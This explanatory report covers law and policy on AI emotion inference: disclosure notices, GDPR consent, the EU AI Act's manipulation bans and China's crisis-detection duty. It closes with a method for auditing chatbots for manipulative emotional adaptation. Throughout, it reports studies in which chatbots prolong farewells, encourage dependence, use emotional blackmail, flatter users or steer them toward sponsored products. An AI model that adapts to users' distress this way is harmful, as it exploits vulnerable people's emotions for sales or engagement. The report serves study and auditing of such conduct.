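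Recognising a manipulative tactic may help more than knowing that AI is involved. In the farewell experiments, a chatbot's hint that it had one more thing to say was less likely to keep people talking if they perceived manipulative intent. But those people became suspicious on their own during the conversation, and they may have been more sceptical to begin with. A general notice 15 minutes earlier might not have had the same effect.

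The virtual-reality experiment with heart-rate sensing came closest to testing disclosure of emotion inference, because the researchers told participants about the sensing halfway through, after two conversations. But everyone was told at the same point, so any change afterwards could have come from practice, boredom or the later topics rather than the disclosure. With 24 participants, even a fairly large effect of disclosure would have been hard to detect.

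In a direct test, researchers would randomly give users of the same chatbot no notice, a minimal notice or a detailed one. They would then ask users what the system had inferred, from which signals, and what it had changed as a result. They would also record who turned the feature off and whether the notice altered people's choices. Testing understanding requires far fewer participants than testing persuasion. About 100 people per group is enough to distinguish a notice that 40% of people understand from one that 60% understand, so a bank could run that test before launch.

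Notices can also have unwanted effects. Someone who reads that a system "recognises" emotions may think it is much more accurate than it is, and trust its judgement of her feelings over her own. If callers learn that angry people reach a human agent sooner, some will shout. The bank can avoid this by offering everyone the same route to a human.

Even a notice that few people read can restrain the company that has to write it. A bank would find it hard to publish "We wait until you sound most frightened before offering you insurance", because its lawyers or a journalist might read it even if customers didn't. This may be the best argument for detailed notices. It doesn't support the legal minimum, which lets the bank leave out its reasons and so avoid writing that sentence.

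### Two notices for the same bank chat

Suppose the bank's chat estimates distress from words and typing rhythm. When the estimate is high, it writes shorter replies and offers a member of staff sooner. This notice would probably meet the legal minimum if it appeared prominently at the start of the chat:

> You are chatting with an AI system. It uses emotion recognition.

The first sentence meets the separate duty to disclose that the customer is talking to AI, and the second meets Article 50(3). A cautious bank might add "from the way you type", because the European Commission expects notices to be easy to understand. The Commission's computer-game example also mentions the player's face.

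The notice leaves out the analysis of the customer's words, which probably contributes most to the estimate. It also omits what the chat does with the estimate, how often the estimate is wrong, whether the bank keeps it, and whether she can refuse. She couldn't use the notice to judge whether the adaptation serves her interests, because the same 11 words would be equally true of a chat that used her distress to sell her something.

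A better notice would be:

> You are chatting with an AI system. It estimates how distressed you are from your words and typing rhythm, and it is often wrong. If you seem distressed, it writes shorter replies and offers to connect you with a member of staff sooner. We delete the estimate after the chat and do not use it for sales. You can turn the estimate off below and keep using the chat. The AI may still respond to feelings you describe.

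A button below the notice would be labelled "Turn off distress estimates". The last sentence of the notice matters because without it the bank would be promising more than it can deliver. The button can stop the keypress timing and delete the score, but a language model can still infer the customer's mood from her messages.

Giving this notice at the start also avoids one objection to disclosure, that the chat would have to interrupt a frightened customer to tell her she seems frightened. If a reply seems odd, she can reread the notice to see what the chat might do.

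The longer notice has 75 words and would take half a minute to read aloud at 150 words a minute, which is a long time for a caller whose money may still be leaving her account. On the phone, the bank could say "This assistant estimates distress from your voice and may change how it speaks; say 'stop' to turn that off", then send the details by text message.

It still doesn't give error rates for customers who have a tremor or write in a second language, or name the outside company that may supply the classifier. The most important omission is the outcome the bank uses to tune the chat. If that is the number of cards blocked, the bank could tell the customer so in one more sentence. If it is sales, the promise not to use the estimate for sales could be true when written and misleading a few months later, after tuning has led the chat to pick out the distressed customers most likely to buy.

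## Asking users: consent, and uses that consent cannot permit

When a bank notifies a customer that its assistant is estimating her distress, it still hasn't asked for her consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank sometimes has to ask. The AI Act bans some uses of emotion inference even if she would agree to them. By contrast, rules in China and some US states require certain chatbots to look for signs of distress in their users.

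### Budapest Bank and its callers

*Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, describes a Hungarian decision from February 2022 about Budapest Bank. The bank recorded all its customer-service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated how each caller had felt. It ranked callers by how likely they were to be angry or dissatisfied, and staff chose which of them to call back. The bank kept the results for 45 days.

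Callers did not know about this analysis and could not object to it. The Hungarian authority fined the bank about €650,000 and ordered it to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so lawfully. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank also used the results to rate its staff.

Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. Another is legitimate interests, which requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people affected. As CMS explains, the authority did not consider AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself, but the bank had not weighed these interests properly. The bank had rated the analysis high-risk in its own assessment without offering a real remedy. A more careful bank might therefore be allowed to analyse callers' emotions without their consent, though it would still have to inform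 them and let them object.

### What counts as consent under the GDPR

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must give it by a clear action and be able to withdraw it just as easily. The bank's longer chat notice came with an opt-out button for distress estimates. To rely on consent, the bank would have to leave the estimates off until the customer turned them on.

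Stricter rules cover special categories of data, which include health data and biometric data used to identify someone. Companies need an extra justification to use such data, often explicit consent, such as a box the user ticks beside a sentence that names the data and the purpose. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly.

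Emotion data have no category of their own, so their status depends on what the company infers and why.

| What the company has | Probable status under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| A score of "fear, 0.7" from one call | Ordinary personal data |
| A voice pattern used to confirm who is calling | Biometric data in a special category |
| An estimate that a user is depressed | Health data |
| A note that a user may be suicidal | Health data |
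| Months of heart-rate data used to estimate stress | Health data |

The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, which keeps its own definition, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). A fear score from an anonymous caller's voice can therefore trigger the AI Act's duty to give notice without triggering the GDPR's rule on explicit consent.

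### Biometric and neural data in the United States

US state laws depend more on the type of signal. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get a written release before collecting someone's fingerprint, voiceprint, retina or iris scan, or scan of hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if it does so recklessly or intentionally.

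The list includes voiceprints but not typing rhythm or heart rate. A company that estimates fear from someone's voice without trying to recognise the speaker can argue that it never makes a voiceprint. The Act also exempts financial institutions covered by the main federal financial privacy law, so a typical bank wouldn't need a release anyway.

Newer laws protect neural data. California's definition covers information from measuring the activity of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. It clearly covers data from a brain-sensing headset. It does not cover a guess from someone's voice that she is afraid, and it probably does not cover a guess from her pulse, although the nervous system helps control the heart. Colorado also protects neural data, but only if a company uses or intends to use the data for identification.

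Colorado requires companies to get consent before they process sensitive data, while California mainly gives people a right to limit how companies use such data. Neither state's neural-data rule gives much protection to someone whose chatbot infers her mood from her words.

### Why consent is difficult for emotion inference

A customer who has just lost £900 will probably agree to anything she thinks she must accept to reach the fraud team. The bank can ask earlier, for example when she opens her account, and treat silence as a refusal. If it has to ask during the call, it can limit her agreement to that call and ask again a few days later before keeping anything. Asking only callers who sound calm wouldn't solve the problem, because the bank would have to estimate their distress before it had permission to.

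People also can't foresee everything a company might infer. A user who agrees to typing analysis "to improve support" is unlikely to expect an estimate of her risk of mania, although researchers have looked for signs of mania in how people use backspace. A request for specific consent should therefore name the states the system infers, and the company should ask again before inferring a new one. This works for a classifier with a fixed list of outputs, but a company can't list everything a language model might infer about a user. The company can still make promises about how it will use inferences, for instance that no offer will depend on a user's mood.

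Companies may also bundle emotion inference with a voice feature. Someone who allows an app to use her microphone has agreed to talk to it, but she may not know that it will respond to her tone. Under the GDPR, consent is less likely to be freely given if a company requires it for a service that doesn't need the data. Google's affective dialog is a separate setting, so a bank would find it hard to claim that its voice assistant can't work without it. But turning the setting off may not stop a speech model from responding to tone. To honour a refusal fully, the bank could give the model only a transcript of the caller's speech, though this would make the conversation somewhat slower and less natural.

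A caller can't consent for the people around her either. The microphone may pick up a crying child or a partner shouting in the next room. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese law firm's analysis, warns that companion robots make this worse, because they sense continuously in homes and hospitals and people nearby may not notice. A bank can set its system to discard other voices, but the system has to process them briefly to distinguish them from the caller's. It should at least not score them for emotion or store them.

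### Four remedies compared

If companies asked for consent to infer an emotion separately from consent to act on it, a customer could accept a calmer voice but refuse offers based on her mood. Separate consent directly addresses the worry about hidden goals. But each extra question makes people more likely to click through without reading, so two clear choices may protect her better than six.

Since July 2026, China has required providers of human-like chatbots to get separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. Many companies had relied on an opt-out, which 段 and colleagues say they may have to change. An earlier draft from China's internet regulator, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), would have required separate consent for training on any of users' conversation data.

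Leaving emotion inference off by default protects people who never open the settings, including those too distressed to make a careful choice. But some people who would benefit will never find the feature. For the bank this loss is small, because it can speak slowly and clearly to everyone who reports fraud, adapting to the caller's problem without estimating her feelings.

Consent can expire, and so can the estimates of a user's emotions. Deleting estimates when a call ends would make it harder to time an offer to a person's mood, because in the 2026 research competition a person's recent moods were more useful than her words for predicting her next one. Budapest Bank's 45-day retention period would have been long enough to build a record of those moods. But a service meant to follow someone's depression over weeks needs a longer history, so the expiry period has to suit the purpose she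 agreed to.

Processing recordings and heart-rate data on the user's device keeps them off the company's servers, where staff could reuse them or hackers could steal them. But a phone that estimates stress privately can still time advertisements for moments when the user is stressed. On-device processing therefore protects confidentiality much better than it protects against manipulation, and it needs to be combined with one of the other remedies.

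### The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain practices since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €140 million, more than twice the maximum for failing to tell callers about emotion recognition.

National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported in early 2026 that none had announced any action. Responsibility is also split among regulators. Under Ireland's proposed law, for example, the central bank would police financial firms and a different body would police employers.

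Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation only when four conditions hold together:

1. A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

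The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they win it better human feedback, much as the chatbots trained on simulated users did. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the company has taken suitable precautions. The technique doesn't have to be hidden, because the ban can also apply when people notice it but can't resist it.

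Consent can still affect whether a technique counts as manipulative. For example, the Commission doesn't consider a language-learning program manipulative if it uses subliminal techniques openly and with the learner's free and informed agreement. A vague line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, because the learner has to understand what she is agreeing to.

### How much harm is significant

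The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission suggests looking at how severe the harm is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. A chatbot that encourages suicide clearly meets the threshold, and so may an AI companion that makes users emotionally dependent to the point of addiction-like behaviour.

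A companion that uses affective computing just to be more appealing does not meet it if the companion is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. A music service that matches songs to users' moods and avoids playing them too many depressing ones also does not meet it.

This threshold can leave out practices like the bank's insurance offer. The Commission describes an almost identical practice, secretly inferring consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, and calls it manipulation. But at £8 a month, or £96 a year, the policy wouldn't cause most customers significant financial harm. Selling it to a million people doesn't necessarily change this, because the Commission says that the number of people affected counts but the effect on individuals must always be significant too.

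The offer may therefore fall outside Article 5 even though it is manipulative. It could still break EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices and doesn't require significant harm. An auditor who finds that Article 5 doesn't apply would still need to check consumer law.

### Age, disability and poverty, but not loneliness

Under Article 5(1)(b), an AI system may not exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their particular social or economic circumstances. This ban has the same harm threshold, but an authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities and then steers them into buying products that promise unrealistic mental health benefits.

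The list of vulnerabilities can include temporary unemployment or heavy debt, but the Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone can experience them. An AI companion that prolongs conversations with lonely adults would therefore be banned only if it met all the conditions of the general ban on manipulation. The same presumably applies to a bank that exploits a customer's fear after a theft, unless it targets her because she is old, disabled or poor.

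This protects the groups legislators could name in advance and gives authorities a fairly clear test. But emotion-adaptive systems can find weak moments in people outside these groups, and that ability distinguishes them from older forms of targeting.

### Emotion inference at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban applies whether or not the system causes harm, and even if the person consents. An employee who depends on her employer for wages, or a pupil who depends on a school for grades, cannot easily refuse. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inference from biometric data, with the following results.

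| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger from their voices | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger from their voices | No |
| An employer analyses job applicants' emotions from their faces | Yes |
| Staff practise with an emotion recognition tool, and the results can't affect their jobs | No |
| An employer infers emotions from employees' typing rhythm | Yes |
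| An employer infers emotions only from what employees write | No |
| A school requires pupils to use a language app that recognises emotions from their voices | Yes |
| Someone uses the same app at home by choice | No |

The ban may cover a tutoring program that offers easier exercises when a pupil seems frustrated, depending on what the program responds to. A school can't use the program if it detects frustration from typing rhythm, but the ban doesn't apply if it relies on what the pupil writes. If it responds only to wrong answers, it may not need to infer an emotion.

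The Commission's treatment of customers follows from the Act's wording, and tracking their anger can help staff cope with difficult calls. Most customers can also change banks, whereas few employees can easily change jobs. That argument is weaker for a woman whose money is disappearing during the call, since she can't take her problem to a competitor. The duty to give notice, the ban on harmful manipulation and data protection law still protect her, but tracking her emotions is not banned outright.

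A call also includes the employee's voice. The Commission accepts that systems aimed at the public will sometimes pick up employees' emotions, but says that deployers must take precautions against this and make sure it doesn't harm employees. A bank can avoid picking up employees' emotions by analysing only the customer's voice. If it then rated staff by how angry their callers sounded, the wording of the ban may not cover that practice, because the inferred emotions would be the customers'. The practice could still harm employees as much as analysis of their own voices.

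### The medical and safety exceptions

The workplace and education ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission reads narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve a certified medical device. An employer may help an autistic employee recognise colleagues' emotions, for example, but may not scan its staff for burnout or depression. General stress monitoring doesn't qualify either, even if the employer calls it a wellbeing programme.

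The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. An employer may measure anxiety or boredom where a lapse of attention would be dangerous, as with heavy machinery or hazardous chemicals, but may not then use the data to judge performance. The employer must also consider whether something less intrusive would work. Detecting a driver's fatigue needs no exception, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions.

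An employer is not allowed to look for signs of depression in an employee's voice, even with good intentions, because the employer has power over the employee. But outside work and education, some laws now require companies to look for signs that a user is in crisis.

### China's duty to detect

China published its final measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures exclude customer-service bots, work assistants and educational tools unless they provide such interaction. They would therefore cover a companion app but not the invented bank's assistant.

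シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, sets out what providers have to do when they find a user in difficulty:

- If her mood swings to an extreme, the service must generate calming replies and encourage her to seek help.
- If she clearly faces a threat to her life or health, or a major loss of property, the provider must step in with help and contact her guardian or emergency contact.
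- If she shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the service must remind her prominently that an AI is generating the replies.

Every user also gets a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. When users register, providers have to collect their ages and the details of a guardian or emergency contact.

The measures also limit what providers do with their knowledge of users' emotions. Providers may not make users emotionally dependent by pleasing them excessively, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They may not make it a goal of the service to replace people's social lives or control their psychology. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop and may not prolong the conversation, which rules out the farewell tactics that researchers found in Western companion apps.

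The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and to have a human take over if a user explicitly proposed suicide. The final text drops both requirements and calls for providers to identify safety risks while protecting privacy.

The difference may be small in practice. A provider can hardly discover an extreme mood without assessing moods, and its safety assessment must cover how it identifies users in extreme situations. 段 and colleagues read the final article as a minimum duty to recognise risks and respond to them. The measures' own fines reach only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and only if someone's life or health is harmed. An order to shut the service down would be a much stronger deterrent.

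### Self-harm protocols in the United States

The self-harm protocols in US companion-chatbot laws have a narrower aim. Most don't require a provider to measure everyone's mood or ring a relative.

The courts may add to the pressure. 段 and colleagues describe a federal case in Florida against Character.AI, a companion app. At an early stage, the court let product liability claims about defects in the app's design go ahead, and did not accept that the First Amendment automatically protects a chatbot's output. If such claims succeed, a company might have to explain why it failed to detect a crisis even where no statute required it to.

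### A duty to detect against a right not to be read

The best case for mandatory detection is that people who need it may not opt in. Someone planning suicide may refuse a monitoring feature, or may have declined it months earlier when she was well. Missing a warning can do irreversible harm, while an unwanted helpline number takes a user a few seconds to read. A chatbot also has to process her messages to answer them, so it would be perverse for the company to ignore a message saying she has bought the pills just because she had not opted in.

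Detecting emotions can also protect people whom fixed categories miss. 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工知能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's measures define vulnerable groups too simply, and propose considering users' mental condition. A lonely 40-year-old may need more protection than a cheerful 70-year-old, but a provider can't give it to her without learning something about her state of mind.

The strongest objection to a legal duty to detect users' emotions is that providers would have to monitor everyone in order to protect some people. People may stop confiding in a chatbot if it might tell their family. The data can also be put to other uses. Policy Circle's *AI regulation*, an opinion piece that otherwise welcomes China's approach, warns that emotion recognition turns intimate states into signals that companies can sell or use for targeted persuasion. A legal duty to detect emotions gives every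 provider a reason to build that capability.

Detection errors strengthen this case. Suppose that 0.15% of a companion app's million weekly users show signs of suicidal intent, the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, far better than most emotion detectors, would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and 9,985 others. Only 12% of the people it flagged would be at risk. If the app contacted the family of everyone flagged, it would needlessly frighten nearly 10,000 families a week. Even when the detector is right, contacting someone can do harm if the emergency contact is a partner the user fears.

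The GDPR doesn't resolve the conflict. An estimate of suicide risk is probably health data, so a provider needs explicit consent or another exception. The exception for protecting a person's vital interests applies only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most chatbot users can consent. EU or national legislators could permit detection in the public interest if they included safeguards.

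Those safeguards could distinguish what a user says from what a system infers. Requiring a system to respond when someone writes that she wants to die takes little inference and interferes little with her privacy. Searching her voice, typing or pulse for hidden despair would interfere much more, and the evidence on accuracy doesn't support making that a duty.

The response should also depend on the strength of the evidence. Showing a helpline number is reasonable even if most alarms are false. Contacting a relative should require a clear statement of imminent danger and, if possible, a person's judgement. China's final text similarly reserves outside contact for clearly apparent dangers.

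Neither duty requires the company to keep the results for other purposes. A law that requires detection can also forbid providers to use the results for sales, advertising or engagement, and set a deadline for deleting them. Without such a rule, a companion app could identify users in despair, as the law requires, and then use the same list to choose which users to keep in conversation.

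## Auditing a system for manipulative adaptation

If a law forbids a company to use distress estimates for sales or engagement, somebody has to check whether the company obeys. Reading the company's written policy isn't enough, because a product can learn to exploit a mood during tuning without anyone instructing it to. An auditor has to compare how the product treats people who differ only in how they seem to feel.

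The invented bank chat from the disclosure example estimates customers' distress from their words and typing rhythm. When it detects distress, it writes shorter replies and offers a member of staff sooner. An auditor wants to know whether it also sells more to distressed customers. She asks the bank for its permitted purposes and tuning records, runs paired tests, and switches the emotion signal off. She also compares real customers with and without adaptation, and repeats these checks after each update.

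### Permitted purposes and tuning records

The bank first writes down what the chat may do with a distress estimate. She could test a statement such as "When the estimate is high, the chat may shorten its replies and offer a member of staff sooner. It may not change which products it mentions, their prices, or how it responds to a goodbye." She couldn't test "Improve the customer experience", because almost any change fits it. To judge the list itself, she can use the four working questions: what the system infers, what changes, whose goal the change serves and whether it would survive disclosure.

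She then asks for the measures the developers trained and tuned on, every version of the system prompt, and the results of all A/B tests, including those for versions the bank rejected. A version deserves a closer look if it increased sales but did worse on blocked cards, or if its gains came mostly from customers with high distress scores.

A prompt's effect depends on the model. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) told two models to put a goal first, such as keeping the user talking or steering her to one option. On a scale from 0 to 10, DeepSeek-V3.2's average scores rose by 0.70 for encouraging dependence and 0.36 for emotional blackmail. A prompt to respect the user's autonomy lowered those scores by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither prompt made much difference to how well a simulated user resisted. If the bank changes its model but keeps its prompt, the auditor therefore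 has to test the combination again.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor sends the same request with different emotional signals. In one version, the customer writes, "There is a £900 payment I don't recognise." In the other, the customer writes "I've been feeling really low today" before the same sentence. To test whether the system responds to typing rhythm, the auditor can replay identical text with different timings between keypresses.

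Any extra sentence might change a reply, so the bank's auditor needs a control. In the tests by Ibrahim and colleagues, a sentence about the user's sadness widened the gap in errors between warm and original models. A sentence about how much depended on the answer did not, which suggests that the sadness mattered, not just the extra sentence. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, uses similar controls. It tests the effect of calling a product a bestseller, then replaces that claim with a dull sentence about a printed identification code. The auditor could use "I'm writing this at my kitchen table" as her control.

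She should also vary the strength of the feeling, because a product may react only above a threshold. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) offers a pattern for this. It attached 415 emotional additions, covering four emotions at different intensities, to questions from a sycophancy test and compared the answers with those given to the same questions without the additions.

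An auditor can use the permitted adaptation to check the test. If sad customers don't get shorter replies or an earlier offer to speak to staff, the chat may not have detected their sadness. Equal sales offers would then be weak evidence of how it treats customers whose sadness it does detect.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a paired test to compare what flight-booking assistants recommended to users who seemed richer or poorer. Each user's message hinted at a well-paid or badly paid job. The assistants had a prompt that suggested favouring sponsoring airlines, and they chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the apparently richer users and 48.6% of the apparently poorer ones. Varying the user's apparent mood instead of their job would make this a test of emotional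 adaptation.

### Outcomes to count

The auditor should choose her outcomes before she sees any results. For the bank chat, six are worth counting.

| Outcome | What to count | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sales offers | Share of conversations with an offer, and when it comes | Everyone who reports fraud gets the offer |
| Prices | Price and terms of the recommended product, and any cheaper one left out | The bank changed its prices between tests |
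| Pressure at goodbye | Share of goodbyes that meet a question, hint or complaint | The customer hasn't finished a security step |
| Agreement with false statements | Share of false beliefs that the chat confirms | The customer's statement was ambiguous |
| Session length | Minutes and messages after the problem is solved | The customer raised a second problem |
| Referral to human help | Share of customers offered a person, and how soon | The bank had no staff available |

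A lower rate of referral for sad customers would be a bad sign, while a higher one is what this bank says it intends.

An audit that counts only false claims would miss most sales pressure. In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a chatbot told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for other books. It added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. Fabrication was only 3 points more common. These differences almost vanished when the chatbot displayed sponsored books without trying to sell them, so they are a reasonable sign of a sales goal.

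### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose the chat makes a sales offer in 10% of neutral conversations, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 13% when the customer sounds sad. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if mood makes no difference (5% significance). She also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of conversations she needs in each condition is approximately:

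n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.13. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. This gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

She therefore needs about 1,770 sad conversations and 1,770 neutral ones. Large differences take far fewer conversations to detect. For a rise from 10% to 20%, 196 per condition would be enough. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and user status, which is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 20 points but not one of 3.

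The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten scripts repeated 177 times each would mostly show how the chat responds to those ten scripts, so she needs many different requests.

Testing several outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm. If an auditor tests ten independent outcomes at 5% significance and mood affects none of them, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by ten and tests each outcome at 0.5%. The critical value in the sample-size formula then rises from 1.96 to 2.81, which increases the required sample to about 3,000 conversations per condition.

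That correction is stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap. They do here, because longer sessions leave more room for sales offers. A less demanding plan is to name sales offers as the main outcome in advance and treat the other nine as leads. If one of those looks suspicious, she tests it again on new conversations.

### Switching the emotion signal off

A paired test can show that the chat treats sad customers differently, but not which part of the product causes the difference. The auditor therefore repeats the test with the distress estimate switched off. The figures in this invented result are the shares of conversations that included a sales offer.

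| | Neutral message | Sad message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate on | 10% | 13% |
| Estimate off | 10% | 12% |

The estimate accounts for one of the three extra points. The other two remain when it is removed, probably because the language model responds to the sad words directly. Removing the estimate would leave most of the problem in place, so the bank would have to change the model's training or instructions. If the bank lets her look inside the model, probes could help her trace the cause.

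This comparison needs more data because it involves four groups. If the estimate caused the whole three-point rise, detecting its effect would take about 3,340 conversations in each group, or more than 13,000 in total. She should also check the logs to confirm that the switch works. If the chat keeps calculating scores after she turns them off, the two rows will match and the estimate will look harmless.

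### A group of customers without adaptation

Scripted conversations show how a chatbot behaves, but not how it affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that the first doesn't always predict the second. In its experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer participants' views on public policy, investments or food supplements. Some versions had only a hidden goal, while others were also told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency.

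In the policy conversations, at least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies with those instructions and 8.8% without them. Yet the two versions often had similar effects on people's beliefs and actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change. An auditor who only counts tactics could therefore misjudge which of two products influences people more.

To measure the effects of emotional adaptation, the bank can randomly assign, say, 5% of customers to a chat without it, then compare the two groups over several months on purchases, cancellations, complaints and how many people blocked their cards in time. The assignment should be random because customers who turn the estimate off themselves may be warier, or less distressed, than those who leave it on.

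The group without adaptation has no distress scores, so the bank needs another way to identify distressed customers in both groups. It can compare everyone who reported a fraud, or ask customers in both groups the same question about how they felt. It should also keep the system's responses to suicidal statements switched on for everyone, because no audit justifies withholding them.

### Repeating the audit after each update

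An update can change the model, the prompt or the measure the bank tunes on, and a model supplier may make changes that the bank didn't ask for. The available models also change quickly. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) tested 60 models between June and September. In its second round, on 22 September, six of them could not run, and the researchers added three models released that day.

The auditor should compare each version with the first audit as well as with the previous version. Suppose five updates each raise the rate of sales offers by one percentage point, taking it from 10% to 15% for sad and neutral customers alike. The paired test would show no gap between moods, and a comparison with the previous version would probably miss each one-point rise.

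The auditor should keep some test scripts secret so that developers can't tune the chatbot to pass them. If the chatbot learns continuously from its users, she has to test it on fixed dates.

### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks give an auditor ready-made scenarios and scoring rules. An early example, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 models with 660 single-turn prompts written to provoke six "dark patterns", including false friendship, flattery and favouring the developer's own brand. All the models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

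*CogManip* is more recent and uses conversations. Yue and colleagues had GPT-4o play a user with a particular weakness in 1,000 four-turn scenarios, from emotional support to shopping. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, which suggests that capable models needn't be manipulative.

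*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 customer-service tasks, 50 of them in banking, in which simulated users have one of 22 emotions and vary in politeness, urgency and trust. It scores assistants on whether they complete the task, and users who become too dissatisfied can leave. An assistant that completed the task would lose no points for also selling an anxious user something she didn't need.

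| Benchmark | Main result | Does it vary the user's emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | Dark patterns in 48% of replies, from 30% to 61% by model | No |
| Yue and colleagues | Four of 13 models averaged above 30 out of 150 | Some users are vulnerable, but there are no matched neutral versions |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 of 23 models recommended the dearer sponsored flight more than half the time | No, it varies wealth |
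| Singh and colleagues | The best model completed 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts | Yes, but it scores task completion |

None of these evaluates whether a chatbot manipulates the same user more when she is sad. Akbulut and colleagues didn't vary users' emotions either. More broadly, Ifländer and colleagues cite a review of 144 open safety datasets that found little coverage of emotional harms. An auditor could write sad and neutral versions of the *CogManip* scenarios and compare how much her own product manipulates the user in each.

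A good benchmark score may not carry over to the bank. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) covers 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including sales, bargaining and sorting an inbox, and finds that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. Rewards affected manipulation most where models could misrepresent what they would do, while task difficulty affected it most where they could distort facts. A model that behaves well in debates therefore still needs testing in fraud calls.

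### How audits go wrong

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. One warning sign is that the results change when a different model plays the user. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GLM-5.3 completed 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts when its close relative GLM-5.2 played the user, but only 31.7% when a Qwen3 model did. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in those with real people. Fixed scripts avoid some of this variation. *Conduct Under Pressure* sends every model the same four increasingly insistent messages regardless of its replies, though a real user would react to them. An auditor can check both methods against a sample of real conversations.

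An average can hide bad treatment of a small group. Suppose the chat raises its rate of sales offers from 10% to 40% for sad customers who have recently been bereaved, who make up 5% of the sample. The overall rate rises only to 11.5%. Detecting that rise would take about 6,700 conversations per condition, compared with about 30 if the test included only bereaved customers. A few scripts with very large differences among many with none would be a sign of this problem. The auditor should test likely targets separately, such as people who are grieving, in debt or lonely, and personally read the conversations with the largest differences.

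Tests of single exchanges miss influence that builds up. Even in the four-turn conversations in *CogManip*, emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependence appeared mainly in the later turns. Short tests would also miss a tenth reply that is pushier than the first, or a change in how the system treats an account after a month. The auditor therefore needs to keep some test accounts in use for weeks, without clearing their memory.

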